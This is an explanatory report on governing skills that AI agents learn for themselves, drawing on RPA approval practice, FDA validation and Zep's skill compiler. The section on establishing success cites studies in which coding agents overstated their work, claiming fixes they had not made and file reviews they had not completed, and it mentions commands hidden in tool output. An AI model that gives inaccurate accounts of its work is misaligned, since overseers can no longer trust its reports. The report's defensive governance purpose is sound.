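# Lifecycle governance of learned agent skills and reusable procedures

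## Learned skills and the stages they pass through

Lifecycle governance of learned agent skills is how an organisation controls the procedures its AI agents write for themselves. It covers who drafts, tests, approves, monitors and withdraws them. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by reading files, running commands or querying a database. It uses the result of each action to choose its next step. By default, it carries nothing over from one job to the next. In their survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of program crash a hundred times and still treats the next one as new.

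A skill is a reusable procedure that an agent can load and follow. It is stored outside the model as instructions, code or both. People write many skills by hand, but an agent or an automatic compiler writes learned skills from earlier runs. A skill library is a collection of skills, together with the means an agent uses to search and retrieve them.

Jiang and colleagues define a skill as four parts, S = (C, π, T, R). C is the applicability condition, a yes-or-no test of whether the skill suits the present situation and goal. π is the procedure itself. T is the termination condition, which determines when the skill has finished, successfully or not. R is the interface: a name, the inputs and what comes back. This definition excludes tools, which are single calls with no decisions inside them; plans, which last for one session; and memories, which record what happened rather than how to act.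 *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, instead distinguishes tools from skills by how they change. A Python function that an outside supplier maintains is a tool, but the same function is a skill if the agent system proposed it, revises it from experience and checks it before use. Li's distinction is more useful for governance because controls have to cover whatever the system can change by itself.

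### What a skill looks like

The most widely used package for skills, devised by the AI company Anthropic, is a folder containing a text file named SKILL.md. The example below is made up but follows the pattern of a PDF skill that Anthropic ships with its model Claude.

```
pdf-form-filling/
  SKILL.md
  scripts/list_fields.py
  scripts/fill_form.py
  references/signatures.md

SKILL.md:
---
name: pdf-form-filling
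description: Fills in PDF forms from a table of values.
  Use when the user supplies a form and the data for it.
metadata:
  version: "1.0"
---
1. Run scripts/list_fields.py to get the name of every field.
2. Match each value to a field. If a value has no field, stop and ask.
3. Run scripts/fill_form.py to write the values into a copy.
4. Compare every field in the copy with the table.
If the form needs a signature, read references/signatures.md first.
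```

An agent loads a skill in three steps, according to the overview on the Agent Skills site. At startup, it loads only the name and description of each skill. When a task matches a description, it reads the full SKILL.md. It then follows the steps, running scripts or opening further files only as needed. This arrangement, called progressive disclosure, is meant to save space in the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once. Agent Skills' *Specification* puts the name and description at about 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and recommends fewer than 5,000 for the body. At those sizes, an agent with 200 skills starts with about 20,000 tokens of names and descriptions instead of up to a million tokens of instructions.

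A skill's description serves as its applicability condition C, so a correct procedure with a loose description will run on the wrong tasks, and a reviewer who checks only the steps will miss the problem. Bundled scripts also matter to reviewers, because the agent may execute code it has never read. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) explains that Claude can run a bundled script without loading its text, which saves context and makes results more consistent.

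### Forms of skill, and which of them a reviewer can check

Researchers use the word "skill" in several quite different senses. Li counts six, and the main body of work uses the four below.

| Form | What it is | Can a person read it? | Can a person edit it directly? | How can a person test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code function | A named program that the agent calls | Yes | Yes | Unit tests, or a trial run in the environment |
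| Written lesson | A short piece of advice that goes into the agent's context | Yes | Yes | Only indirectly, by whether later tasks succeed |
| SKILL.md package | Instructions, with or without scripts | Yes | Yes | Scripts by unit tests; instructions by trial tasks or a judging model |
| Trained adapter | A small set of extra model weights | No | No, it needs more training | Only by probing how the model behaves |

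The adapter is different because it is inside the model, people can't read it, and it works only with a compatible base model. From here on, "skill" means one of the other three.

A skill can be easy to read and still hard to verify. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares five classes of format by what a checker can establish before anyone runs the skill. Plain text allows no such check. A structured header allows a check of the declared inputs, and code allows static analysis. Formal contracts, which state what must hold before and after each step, allow proofs of some properties, but they need special software, which makes them hard to move between agents. The survey found that none of the five classes verifies the written instructions or the activation condition in advance. In a SKILL.md package, these are the body and the description, the two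 parts an agent relies on most.

### From Voyager to an open standard

The idea of stored procedures is older than language models. Jiang and colleagues trace it to the cognitive architectures ACT-R and Soar and to the "options" of reinforcement learning, which already had a starting condition, a policy and a stopping condition. The early landmark among language-model agents is Voyager (2023), which played Minecraft. A curriculum proposed increasingly hard tasks, the model wrote a JavaScript function for each, and the system ran the function in the game. Voyager stored the functions that worked in a library with plain-language descriptions, and later retrieved those whose descriptions were similar to a new task. Little research followed at first. Of the 124 papers in Li's survey, 2 date from 2023, 19 from 2025 and 103 from the first five months of 2026.

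Anthropic built the SKILL.md format for Claude and published it as an open standard, Agent Skills, on 18 December 2025. It presented skills mainly as a way for people to package what they know, but it already advised users to have Claude write down its own successful approaches. It hoped that agents would eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own.

On 22 October 2026 the standard moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, where a steering committee with maintainers from several organisations now directs it. Jones reports in *Agent Skills*, the foundation's announcement, that more than 70 agent platforms support the format and that skills.sh, a popular public registry, lists over a million skills with nearly 280 million installations. Eight months earlier, Qu (2026) reported in *Skills Night* that the same registry had 69,000 skills and 2 million installations. If both counts measure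 the same thing, installations grew about ten times as fast as the number of skills. Neither source separates skills written by people from those written by agents, so the figures show how widely the format is used but not how common learned skills are.

### What the format leaves undefined

The day after the release, Willison (2025) called the specification tiny and "quite heavily under-specified" in a weblog note, *Agent Skills*. To describe skills that change, Li's survey adds three fields to the four-part definition: φ, how revisions may be generated; ν, the check that a version must pass before it enters the library; and ≺, the lineage of which version replaced which. In a SKILL.md file, the description corresponds roughly to C, the body to π and the name to part of R. The format has no field for φ, ν or ≺, and a stopping condition appears only if the skill's author writes one into the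 steps.

A SKILL.md file does not have to record whether a person or an agent wrote it, which runs it came from, what tests it passed, who approved it or when that approval expires. A version number is optional free-form metadata. The project's validator checks that the header is well formed and the name follows the rules, so a folder containing a dangerous procedure can pass.

Ordinary version control fills part of the gap, since a team can keep skill folders in a code repository. But Li points out that a repository's history shows who edited a file and when, but not which run or check justified admitting the skill. Companies therefore add their own controls around the format. Jones describes the marketing firm Brainlabs, where staff submit skills through a shared workspace and a person reviews each one before it reaches the agents. Conformity with Agent Skills is therefore not evidence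 that skills are controlled, though this is no criticism of it as a packaging standard.

### Why a wrong skill does more harm than a wrong answer

A flaw in a learned skill can keep spoiling tasks from the skill's release until someone discovers it, whereas a wrong answer spoils one task and the person who asked is usually there to notice. If the flaw shows up in one use in fifty and agents load the skill 400 times a week, it causes eight bad outcomes a week. Each one looks like routine handling because the agent followed its procedure.

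Most agents that follow a skill did not write it. The agent that wrote it had the whole trace (the ordered record of the attempt and its outcome), including false starts and lucky guesses, but later agents get only the tidy instructions. Jiang and colleagues note that a compromised skill in a shared repository affects every agent that uses it, and that errors compound when a system builds new skills from flawed ones.

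A successful run does not guarantee a sound skill. Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Holding a Steady Course* that a run may mix useful steps with useless or harmful ones and still reach the right result, or may pass some checks while failing others. In their tests, the weakest of three Claude models scored lower with the accumulated skills and lessons than without them.

A skill that works well at first may still need to be retired later. *SkillForge* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 318 retirements of skills during the training of agents on household, shopping and search tasks. In 57 per cent of them, the skill had earlier reached "stable", the highest status in the scheme. These skills were retired because the model had improved until their advice held it back, but a change in the environment can have the same effect. Approval of a skill therefore needs to be open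 to later revision.

### Six states

Each version of a skill needs a known status at all times, assigned by someone with the authority to do so. The six states below are a synthesis of several published schemes, with the roles a business would need.

| State | Meaning | Who may move a skill into it | Can agents retrieve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Someone is still writing or revising it | The author: an agent, a compiler or a person | No |
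| Candidate | The text is fixed and waits in staging, apart from live use, for tests and a decision | The author, by submitting it | No; only the test set-up can load it |
| Provisional | Admitted, with few users, narrow authority or close supervision | An approver other than the author, or a rule that the approver has set | Yes, within those limits |
| Established | Later use has confirmed it | The approver, on evidence from use | Yes, within its approved scope |
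| Suspended | Withdrawn while someone investigates | An automatic monitor, an operator or the owner, without prior approval | No |
| Retired | Withdrawn for good, with its record kept | The owner, or a rule that the owner has set | No |

Each version of a skill has its own state. Version 3 can be established while version 4 is still a candidate, which makes rollback to an earlier version possible. A version can also be retired for one model only. A candidate that fails goes back to draft or is retired with the reasons on file. A suspended skill returns to use only after requalification, a renewed test of whether its approval still holds. Many parties may stop a skill, but the right to release one is deliberately limited to a few.

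The closest published work is Fan and colleagues' scheme, which tracks each claim within a skill separately. Draft claims stay hidden from the agent until a second task supports them. The agent can see provisional and confirmed claims. Contradicted and retired claims are hidden but stay on record, and their identifiers cannot be reused. A language model proposes new skills, and a fixed program decides whether to accept them.

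Other systems divide the stages differently, and they differ mostly in who decides when a skill changes stage. Ge and colleagues have trial, active, stable and retired skills, and agents can retrieve skills even at the trial stage. A trial skill becomes active after a set number of uses, whatever its success rate. That is reasonable in a simulator, where a failed episode does no harm, but a poor model for an office. *From Memory to Skills* (2026) has probationary, active and archived skills, and counts a user's explicit rejection towards archiving. In *OpenKAGE* (2026), agents write skills from programs that ran successfully that day, with no independent test, and only the agent that wrote a skill may revise or retire it. An agent that misjudged its own run will probably misjudge the resulting skill in the same way, which is why the table has a separate approver. *A Contract-Centered Architecture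 for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) is closer to business practice. It validates skills before a staged release, and retiring a skill ends its activation but preserves its history.

Commercial catalogues have begun to offer similar states. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, launched a preview of a registry in which administrators can approve records before developers can find them. The statuses in AWS's *GetRegistryRecord* include draft, pending approval, approved, rejected and deprecated, and according to AWS's *SDK for PHP V3* a deprecated record is no longer discoverable. The auto-approval setting matters to auditors because, according to AWS's documentation, it sends submitted records straight to approved, without review as candidates.

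The lifecycle surveys organize the same process by activity instead of by a skill's standing. Li lists eight stages. Evidence acquisition and proposal produce drafts. Verification and admission covers the candidate state and the decision that ends it. The possible outcomes are mature, tentative, quarantined and rejected, which are close to established, provisional, suspended and refused. Storage and retrieval concern skills in use, while maintenance and repair includes suspension and retirement. Distillation, which can move a procedure into model weights, is a side branch, and governance runs alongside all the other stages.

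Jiang and colleagues list seven stages: discovery, practice, distillation, storage, retrieval, execution and evaluation. Storage comes directly after distillation, so a team following the list literally could release a skill that nobody had independently tested. Their separate scheme of trust tiers partly addresses this gap. A skill first acts under supervision, earns autonomy through repeated reliable use and loses it after a single safety violation, much as a provisional skill becomes established and can fall back. Badhe and colleagues list nine stages, from discovery to security governance, and include the check before admission in the first. They describe decommissioning as the end of the lifecycle but don't give it its own stage.

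## How industry moves scripts and software robots into production

Companies were deciding whether automated procedures were ready for live use long before AI agents began writing their own. Much of their experience comes from robotic process automation (RPA), in which a script operates software through its user interface, as an office worker would. The script, usually called a robot or bot, signs in to an application, reads a value from one screen, types it into another and presses a button. This lets a company automate work in old systems that have no programming interface.

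An attended robot helps an employee, who starts it and lets it use their account. An unattended robot runs on a server under its own account, often on a schedule. Both follow a predefined sequence, so a reviewer can in principle read every step before the robot runs. Companies still move robots through separate environments. Developers build the robot in the first, and testers check it in a second that resembles the live one. The robot handles real records only after it moves to production.

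### One robot's route at the US Department of Agriculture

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) moved its robotic process automation (RPA) programme from its finance office to its chief information officer in December 2019 to create one service for the whole department, according to USDA's *Beginning with Robotic Process Automation (RPA)*. Potomac Officers Club's *USDA looking to expand use of robotic process automation in FY2022* describes a robot meant to help the Forest Service process wildfire contractors' invoices faster by using text recognition to read them. A robot of this kind goes through the nine steps in USDA's *RPA Development Process*. A central team, the Center of Excellence, runs these steps.

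| Step | What it produces | Who acts or decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | Part A of an intake form, describing the opportunity | The requestor applies; the governance board assesses |
| 2. Evaluation | Part B, with the main elements of the process, chances for reuse and expected return | The leadership team evaluates; the executive committee votes |
| 3. Agreement | Estimates of cost and effort | The requestor agrees to proceed |
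| 4. Definition | A detailed record of the process and a formal agreement on outcomes | The development team walks through the process |
| 5. Development | The robot | The development team |
| 6. Testing | Results of user acceptance testing | The requestor |
| 7. Validation | A code review and a copy running in pre-production | A quality reviewer |
| 8. Production | The live robot and final documentation | The development team deploys it |
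| 9. Operation | Monitoring and a record of the return | The governance board |

Forest Service staff would therefore have to explain the invoice work and agree to the cost before anyone wrote the robot's script. The same staff would later test whether the robot handled invoices as they expected. An agent that learns skills reverses this order, drafting a skill before anyone has asked whether the task should be automated or what a correct result would be.

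Step 8 is the weak point because USDA names a reviewer for the code but no separate person to authorise the release, and the team that built the robot also deploys it. The department's "federated" version spreads the work but leaves one group with even more of the roles that a control system would normally divide. Customers build their own robots, validate the code, deploy to production and manage the result, under the Center's standards and with regular checkpoints.

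### The evidence package and its signatures

USDA's outline does not cover security approval. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles property and purchasing for the US government, documents that part in detail. Under GSA's *Robotic Process Automation (RPA) Security* (2023), a project team assembles a package before a robot can enter production:

- a privacy threshold assessment, and a full privacy impact assessment if the privacy office asks for one, both signed by the chief privacy officer;
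- a process design document, with screenshots and data flow diagrams, which the process owner on the business side and the project owner approve;
- a video of the robot at work, with a spoken explanation, and an extract of its workflow;
- a questionnaire about the robot's attributes and risks, and another about any programming interfaces it uses;
- a form requesting access to the systems it will touch.

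The questionnaire determines who gives final approval. If the answer to every risk question is "no", the robot counts as simple and the RPA programme's security officer can approve it alone. A single "yes" makes the robot complex, so the owners and security staff of every system it will access must agree before the programme's security manager makes the final decision. Business testing and security review may run in parallel to shorten the wait.

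For a complex robot with its own account, the security officer also uses the video, along with the workflow extract, to check the requested permissions and correct them to what the robot needs. A team reviewing a learned skill could check permissions against the skill's traces in the same way, since the traces show which systems the agent actually used.

GSA also ties approval to a particular version. If a change alters the robot's approved security position, the team must submit an updated package that lists every change. If the robot connects to a new system, the design document and related papers must be approved again. GSA allows robots that use AI or machine learning only by exception, with consent from both the programme's security manager and the agency's chief information security officer.

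### Controls that recur across products

RPA vendors build some of the same controls into their software. In ServiceNow's *Migrating the bot process configuration in RPA Hub*, a developer marks a robot as ready, and a release manager then presses the "Migrate" button that appears. Automation Anywhere's *Automation Lifecycle and DevOps* (2023) recommends that someone in a separate role, such as the head of the Center of Excellence, have the right to promote robots. That person can review the logic and documents at that point. In Bizagi's *Send to Production*, the tester attaches a deployment document, the software blocks the release procedure while any bug remains open, and the tester's manager approves or rejects the release.

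An auditor should still check who performed each step. A ServiceNow administrator can both mark a robot as ready and migrate it. Microsoft's *Automation Center of Excellence strategy with the Automation Kit* separates duties even less, because a process owner proposes the automation, builds it and promotes it to production. An approver reviews the idea, but only before the robot is built. Microsoft's companion tools support code review during deployment, so a company can restore the separation.

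Credentials are a second barrier. Neither ServiceNow nor Automation Anywhere copies them when a robot moves between environments, so somebody with authority over the production systems has to set them up again. ServiceNow also leaves sensitive parameter values blank in the new environment. Copying a robot into production therefore doesn't give a developer access to live data. GSA gives unattended robots their own accounts and rotates the passwords automatically. Robots that need the same ordinary permissions may share an account, but one with elevated permissions needs its own.

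A register shows which robots exist, and Automation Anywhere advises updating it when a robot is promoted. USDA's tracker holds each robot's process name, description and type, and the part of the department it serves, as Potomac Officers Club reported. At GSA, the security officer enters a robot when its package arrives and, for a complex robot, adds the approval date later. Registering robots before approval also lets managers see which ones are waiting and for how long.

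The remaining control deals with changes that the robot's owner did not make. Automation Anywhere upgrades customers' sandbox control rooms (the servers from which staff manage robots) several weeks before their standard ones. A team can copy its most important robots into the sandbox and see what the upgrade breaks while the live versions still run on the old release. The customer chooses which robots to copy, and the test covers only those.

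Automation Anywhere also explains that if a company has only one control room, anyone with the right licence and access to the public folder can run a robot as soon as a developer checks it in there for testing. The robot is effectively in production before proper testing has begun. A skill library with a single shared folder has the same flaw, since an agent may retrieve a draft as soon as another agent saves it.

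### When nobody carried out the controls

GSA's experience shows how far written controls can drift from practice. By December 2022 it had 119 active robots and 24 that it had decommissioned. GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024) compares the agency's practice with the rules then in force, and reports that staff had not carried out three of the main ones:

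- Baseline monitoring should have raised an alert when a robot read or moved more data than authorised. The programme never developed the ability to do it.
- The staff who ran each robot should have reviewed its activity logs every week. Nobody had given them access to the logs.
- Each robot should have had a full annual review before its approval continued. The programme did not complete these reviews.

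Managers told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic. In February 2023 the managers published the revised guide described above, dropping the requirements for baseline monitoring, weekly log reviews and full annual reviews. The revised guide still has a section headed "Bot Annual Review", but the yearly duty is now mainly to update the privacy documents.

GSA did no better at retiring robots. Its rules required it to remove access within 14 days of decommissioning a robot, but it missed that deadline for 55 of the 56 people assigned to run the 24 decommissioned robots. For almost ten months, seven people kept access to a robot that had handled social security numbers and similar data. The programme's director said GSA had not removed access for any of the 13 developers either, and explained that nobody had considered how to decommission robots when setting up the programme.

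GSA accepted the recommendations but disputed part of the finding, replying that its technical controls made it impossible for a robot to delete thousands of records by mistake before anyone noticed. The auditors reported a risk of exposure but no actual loss, so the case provides evidence about whether people perform controls but little about how often robots do damage. The log reviews still show that an organisation can assign a check to a named person and record it in policy, yet make it impossible to perform.

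### Standard changes

ITIL, the best-known body of guidance on IT service management (running technology for an organisation's users), separates changes into three types. Someone must assess and authorise each normal change. Emergency changes follow a faster route. Standard changes are routine, low-risk, well understood and fully documented, and staff can carry them out without asking for permission each time.

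A standard change needs a full risk assessment only when someone creates or alters the procedure. Suppose a team wants to give new employees access to a shared mailbox. The approver examines the written procedure once, including who may request access and how to reverse a mistake. Staff can then follow it repeatedly without another risk assessment. If the team later wants to grant access to payroll folders in the same way, the existing authorisation does not cover it.

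An admitted skill works much like a standard change, because a person approves a procedure once and agents use it many times. This is safe only if later uses are the same as the first. That is nearly always true for a script, but an agent following written steps may take a different action when a ticket is worded differently. The approval therefore has to set limits on what the agent may do as well as describe the steps.

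### Validation and requalification in regulated manufacturing

Makers of medicines and medical devices face a stricter rule that requires them to show that software is fit for its intended use and to keep it that way. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this a "validated state". *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* is the FDA's current advice for medical-device makers, and it expressly covers bots, automatic workflows and AI tools. The FDA issued it on 3 February 2026 to replace a version from September 2025.

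The advice is not binding, although manufacturers must still validate their software. The advice does not apply to general business software such as accounting applications, so most companies would be adopting the method voluntarily. A manufacturer first defines what each function is for. It then lists the reasonably foreseeable failures, even unlikely ones, and asks whether any could lead to a quality problem that compromises safety. The answer determines how much testing and evidence the function needs.

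Two of the FDA's examples show why the same function can need different treatment. In the first, software orders materials and delivers them to the production line, and a qualified person checks them before use. A mix-up would be inconvenient, but the person should catch it, so the manufacturer rates the risk as intermediate. In the second, the software also performs the final check. The risk is then high because no person would catch an error before the materials are used. A reviewer of a learned skill would likewise have to find out what happens after the agent finishes, which the text of the skill may not reveal.

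Testing can be scripted, with written cases and expected results, or unscripted, where testers explore the software or try failures they know from experience. The FDA suggests more rigour for high-risk functions but does not demand a particular method. It recommends that the record contain:

- the intended use and the result of the risk analysis;
- a description of the tests, the problems found and how the manufacturer dealt with them;
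- a conclusion on whether the software is acceptable for that use;
- who tested it and when, with a reviewer's approval where appropriate.

An approval record can be short. The FDA's sample record for a low-risk spreadsheet identifies version 1.2, lists five tests and reports that typing text into a number field caused an error. The manufacturer added a rule to block such entries and tested again. A reader can tell which version somebody approved and what that person knew about its faults. A SKILL.md file is not required to record this much.

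Under Annex 11 to the European Union's rules on good manufacturing practice, manufacturers should change a computerised system or its configuration after release only by following a defined procedure (European Commission, 2011). They should document the reason for changing or deleting relevant data. They should also evaluate the system periodically, including its current functions and record of deviations, to confirm that it remains valid.

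Requalification happens in this later period. Manufacturers first qualify equipment by checking, in stages, that it is installed correctly, operates across its intended range and performs under routine conditions. After a change or a set interval, they requalify it by gathering new evidence that it still meets those criteria. Under the companion Annex 15, a manufacturer that uses a fixed interval should justify its length and consider whether small changes have added up. Periodic review is lighter, since staff read the records to decide whether the old evidence still holds and may conclude that no new test is necessary. The FDA uses the related word "revalidation" and notes that its extent must be proportionate to risk.

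European rules are changing to take account of AI. The European Medicines Agency's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2026 for sending the Commission a revised Annex 11 and a new Annex 22 on artificial intelligence. According to *What triggers the recent Changes in EU GMP?*, the draft Annex 22 covers a model's intended use, performance measures, test data, change control, monitoring, and human review where necessary. The final revision of Annex 15 is due later, in April 2028, according to GMP Publishing's *EMA* (2026). Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers* reports that manufacturing requirements for veterinary medicines, previously guidance, became directly binding in July 2026 and include an annex on computerised systems.

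### Whether outside approval prevents failures

Collecting all these signatures takes time, and research on software teams gives some reason to doubt that it makes changes safer. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now at Google Cloud, surveys people who build and run software. *Accelerate* (2018), by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, used its data to compare teams with different approval rules. Teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board released less often, took longer to get a change into production and recovered more slowly from failures, and their changes failed no less often. Teams that relied on review by colleagues, or had no approval process at all, performed better. DORA's 2019 report again found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes.

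The explanation is plausible because a board that meets weekly sees a summary of a change, while a colleague sees the code. Delay also encourages teams to bundle changes, and a large bundle is harder to test and undo. But the evidence is survey answers and correlations, so teams with fragile systems may have adopted heavy approval because of earlier failures. A software team can also often reverse a bad release in minutes, whereas a company may never recover a payment sent to the wrong supplier.

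The usual reply is that approval should scale with risk. GSA adopted this approach in 2020, when it split robots into simple and complex and stopped requiring system owners to approve the simple ones. The FDA's advice follows the same principle. *Accelerate* offers only modest support for it, since its survey found that teams that sought approval just for high-risk changes did neither better nor worse on delivery. Tiered approval is probably a sensible way to avoid the work of reviewing everything, but the survey does not establish that the remaining reviews catch dangerous changes. Whether they do depends on the reviewer seeing the evidence and having time to examine it.

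### From scripts to learned skills

A script runs as written, whereas a language model interprets a skill afresh on every use. If an application's screen changes, a scripted robot usually stops or clicks in the wrong place, and staff can trace the fault to a line. A model may find the moved button without help, which is an advantage over RPA, but it may also bypass a step that existed for a reason. The company or its supplier can also replace the model, which changes the agent's behaviour while the skill's text, version number and approval stay the same. Reviews triggered only by file edits will miss this change.

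The other difference is that agents could produce skills much faster than people build robots. GSA started its programme in 2018 and had built 143 robots by the end of 2022, or two to three a month, yet it still failed to complete its annual reviews. An agent that drafted one skill each working day would reach 143 in about seven months. If each candidate took three hours to review, one agent would need 15 hours of review a week, and ten agents would need four full-time reviewers. Companies will have to limit how many candidates people review and use automatic checks to reject many of the rest, while keeping human approval for the skills that can do the most harm.

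| Practice for scripts and robots | Does it carry over to learned skills? | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Separate developer, tester and releaser | Yes | The agent that wrote the skill counts as its developer and should not release it |
| Credentials set afresh in production | Yes | The skill contains no secrets; someone grants the agent access separately |
| Register of robots | Yes | Each entry also needs the source runs and the models tested |
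| Sandbox with early platform upgrades | Yes | It must receive new model versions too |
| Business case before development | Only in reverse order | A person decides whether a finished draft is worth testing |
| Reading the code before release | In part | This works for bundled scripts; written instructions also need trial tasks |
| One passing result for each test case | No | The same instructions can lead to different actions, so testers must repeat the trials |
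| Standard change, approved once | In part | Approval must also limit the actions an agent may take |
| Requalification after a change | Yes | A new model counts as a change even if nobody has edited the skill |
| A person reviews every release | Not at high volume | Automatic checks filter candidates, and people review by risk |

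## Turning an agent's runs into a documented candidate skill

Turning an agent's finished runs into a candidate skill takes seven steps: record the trace, establish whether the task succeeded, select the evidence, draft the skill, check each claim against the trace, remove details specific to a single case, and hold the result in staging. Zep, which makes memory software for AI agents, sells a service that covers all seven. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the service's design and tests it. Zep's changelog lists the service as generally available.

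### An invented example: duplicate invoices

In this invented example, a company's accounting software opens a ticket whenever two invoices look alike, and an AI agent works through the tickets. The agent can read invoices, purchase orders and delivery records, and it can put an invoice on hold. It can't pay anyone or change a supplier's bank details.

In the first invented ticket, a packaging supplier emailed an invoice for €4,180 and uploaded the same invoice to the company's portal two days later. The agent put the emailed copy on hold, which was a mistake because a manager had already approved it for payment. A clerk reversed the hold and reopened the ticket. On its second attempt, the agent held the portal copy instead, and the company paid the supplier once. A week later, the agent resolved a similar ticket about a cleaning firm on its first attempt. The company now has three traces,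 one of a failure and two of successes.

### Recording the run

A trace in Zep's service holds the task's objective, its outcome and an ordered list of events, such as the model's messages, its tool calls and their results. It leaves out the model's hidden reasoning. The traces of the two successful runs in the invented example therefore show that the agent opened both copies of the invoice and put the later one on hold, but not why it chose that one. Whoever drafts the skill has to infer the reason and may get it wrong.

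### Establishing whether the task succeeded

An agent's closing message is poor evidence of what it did, though it is the easiest to collect. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports by coding agents with the records of their work. In 37 per cent of the reports, at least one claim was false or went further than the records allowed. The paper also examined claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected, and 69 per cent of these overstated success. In one case, an agent reported that it had fixed a database's missing tables, but its code discarded every command that would have created them.

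In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files small enough for the models to take in whole. They counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line unique to it. Agents still missed at least one file in 67.9 per cent of runs. In 80.4 per cent of those incomplete runs, the final response either claimed a full review or did not mention that the review was incomplete. A skill drafted from such a run could teach later agents to skip files too.

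A success message from the software may also be wrong. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a model that returned an item to an online shop, received a forged success response and finished without checking the order's status. So the invented agent should reopen an invoice after placing a hold, to check that the hold is there.

Zep's service stores the reported outcome separately from its verification strength, which has three levels: none, self-reported and independent. An agent can submit only self-reported verification, and the service ignores any higher level the agent claims. A tool or outside system can submit independent verification once it is registered as a verifier, and so can a person with the right permission.

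This arrangement establishes who vouched for a result, but the verifier may still be mistaken. A clerk who confirms tickets without reading them can still qualify as an independent verifier. A scoring platform can also qualify, once a person has registered it and chosen the score that counts as success. An auditor should therefore find out what each registered verifier checks. If two verifications of the same trace conflict, the service will not automatically admit a skill based on that trace.

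The invented company treats the agent's "resolved" as a self-report and the clerk's confirmation as independent evidence. Better evidence comes later, when the payment ledger shows that the supplier received exactly one payment, so the company waits for the next payment run before using a trace.

### Selecting the evidence

Zep groups a first attempt and its retries into an attempt family, and counts families instead of traces. The three invented traces therefore count as two families supporting the skill, one for each ticket. Without this rule, ten attempts at one ticket could look like ten separate sources of evidence.

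Only independently verified successes can support a new skill. The service keeps failed attempts for contrast, and a draft may cite them to support a warning but not a step. For example, the first invented attempt could support a warning that holding the wrong copy delays a legitimate payment.

The service also compiles skills for one kind of task at a time and leaves out traces that it can't classify with enough confidence. Neo4j's *Agent Skills (Preview)*, the documentation for a similar service, likewise recommends building a skill around one coherent procedure, because a workspace full of unrelated tasks may not yield a useful skill.

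The compiler finds relevant traces by reading a short summary of each, written by a language model. Each claim in a summary must cite events in the trace, and ordinary program code deletes any claim whose citation it can't match. The compiler then reads the events themselves, so a summary never counts as evidence. It also records which traces it read and which it left out, so a reviewer can tell whether an exception missing from the skill was absent from the evidence or appeared in a trace the compiler never read.

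### Drafting the skill and checking its claims

Two language-model roles share the next stage. The Reflector drafts, the Curator checks the draft, and program code controls what passes between them:

1. The Reflector proposes a new skill, a change to an existing one, a merger of related skills, a report of a conflict, or no change. It cites the events behind each claim and replaces names and numbers from particular cases with placeholders.
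2. Program code confirms that every cited event exists and that the service may use it for this skill.
3. A scanner looks for details of particular cases, such as names, credentials and private web addresses. It also looks for instructions that came from a tool's output, since an attacker could hide a command in an invoice.
4. The Curator marks each claim as supported or unsupported and compares the proposal with existing skills. It then accepts or rejects the proposal.
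5. The service writes out the accepted skill in full, and a scanner checks it again.

Chalef and colleagues separate writing a procedure from checking claims because checking is a narrower job and separate verdicts leave a record for auditors. The two roles can also use different models, which makes them less likely to misread the trace in the same way.

Suppose the first draft of the invented skill contains this step: "Open supplier account 40-77193 and list its unpaid invoices." That account belongs to the packaging supplier, so an agent handling another supplier's ticket would search the wrong account, find no second invoice and perhaps close the ticket. The step also reveals the account number to anyone who can read the skill.

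The Reflector should have used a placeholder for the account number, but two later checks can catch the mistake. The scanner can flag the number as a detail of one case and stop the proposal. If the scanner misses it, the Curator can reject the step as a general rule because the agent opened a different account for the cleaning firm. The service records the rejection and passes it to the Reflector on the next run. The new draft reads: "Open the account of the supplier named on the ticket."

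Account numbers are fairly easy to spot. A step that applies only to invoices "under €5,000" would be harder to judge, because the limit could be company policy or a coincidence in the two tickets. Someone who knows the invented company's rules would have to decide which it is.

### When there is only one success

Some tasks are so rare that a company might wait a year for a second success, so Zep allows a skill with one supporting attempt family, under stricter rules. The procedure may not keep any identifier from the source events, and its scope may not extend beyond the tools and environments that appear in them. An admitted skill starts as provisional and ranks lower in search than a better-supported one. Later successes can widen its scope and raise its status.

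Zep promotes a skill from provisional status as soon as a second attempt family supports it, but two successes are very little evidence, especially if the cases are similar.

### What Zep's experiment measured

Chalef and colleagues tested whether skills from a strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, help cheaper models. Opus attempted every task, and the service compiled skills from its verified successes and admitted them automatically. Three cheaper models then attempted the same tasks with and without the skills, at several levels of reasoning effort. This gave 26 comparisons across three benchmarks: bank customer service (τ³-bench), writing code to operate everyday apps (AppWorld) and office administration under written policies (EnterpriseOps-Gym).

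Scores were higher with skills than without them in all 26 comparisons, by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Teacher's pass rate | Gain on all tasks | Gain where the teacher's success fed a skill | Gain on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-bench banking | 97 | 57.2% | 5.2 to 15.5 | 17.0 | 0.6 |
| AppWorld | 147 | 97.3% | 4.5 to 18.8 | 5.9 to 22.2 | −1.4 to 2.1, with one result of 9.0 |
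| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 625 | 52.8% | 8.4 to 11.4 | 11.0 to 18.2 | 2.0 to 5.6 |

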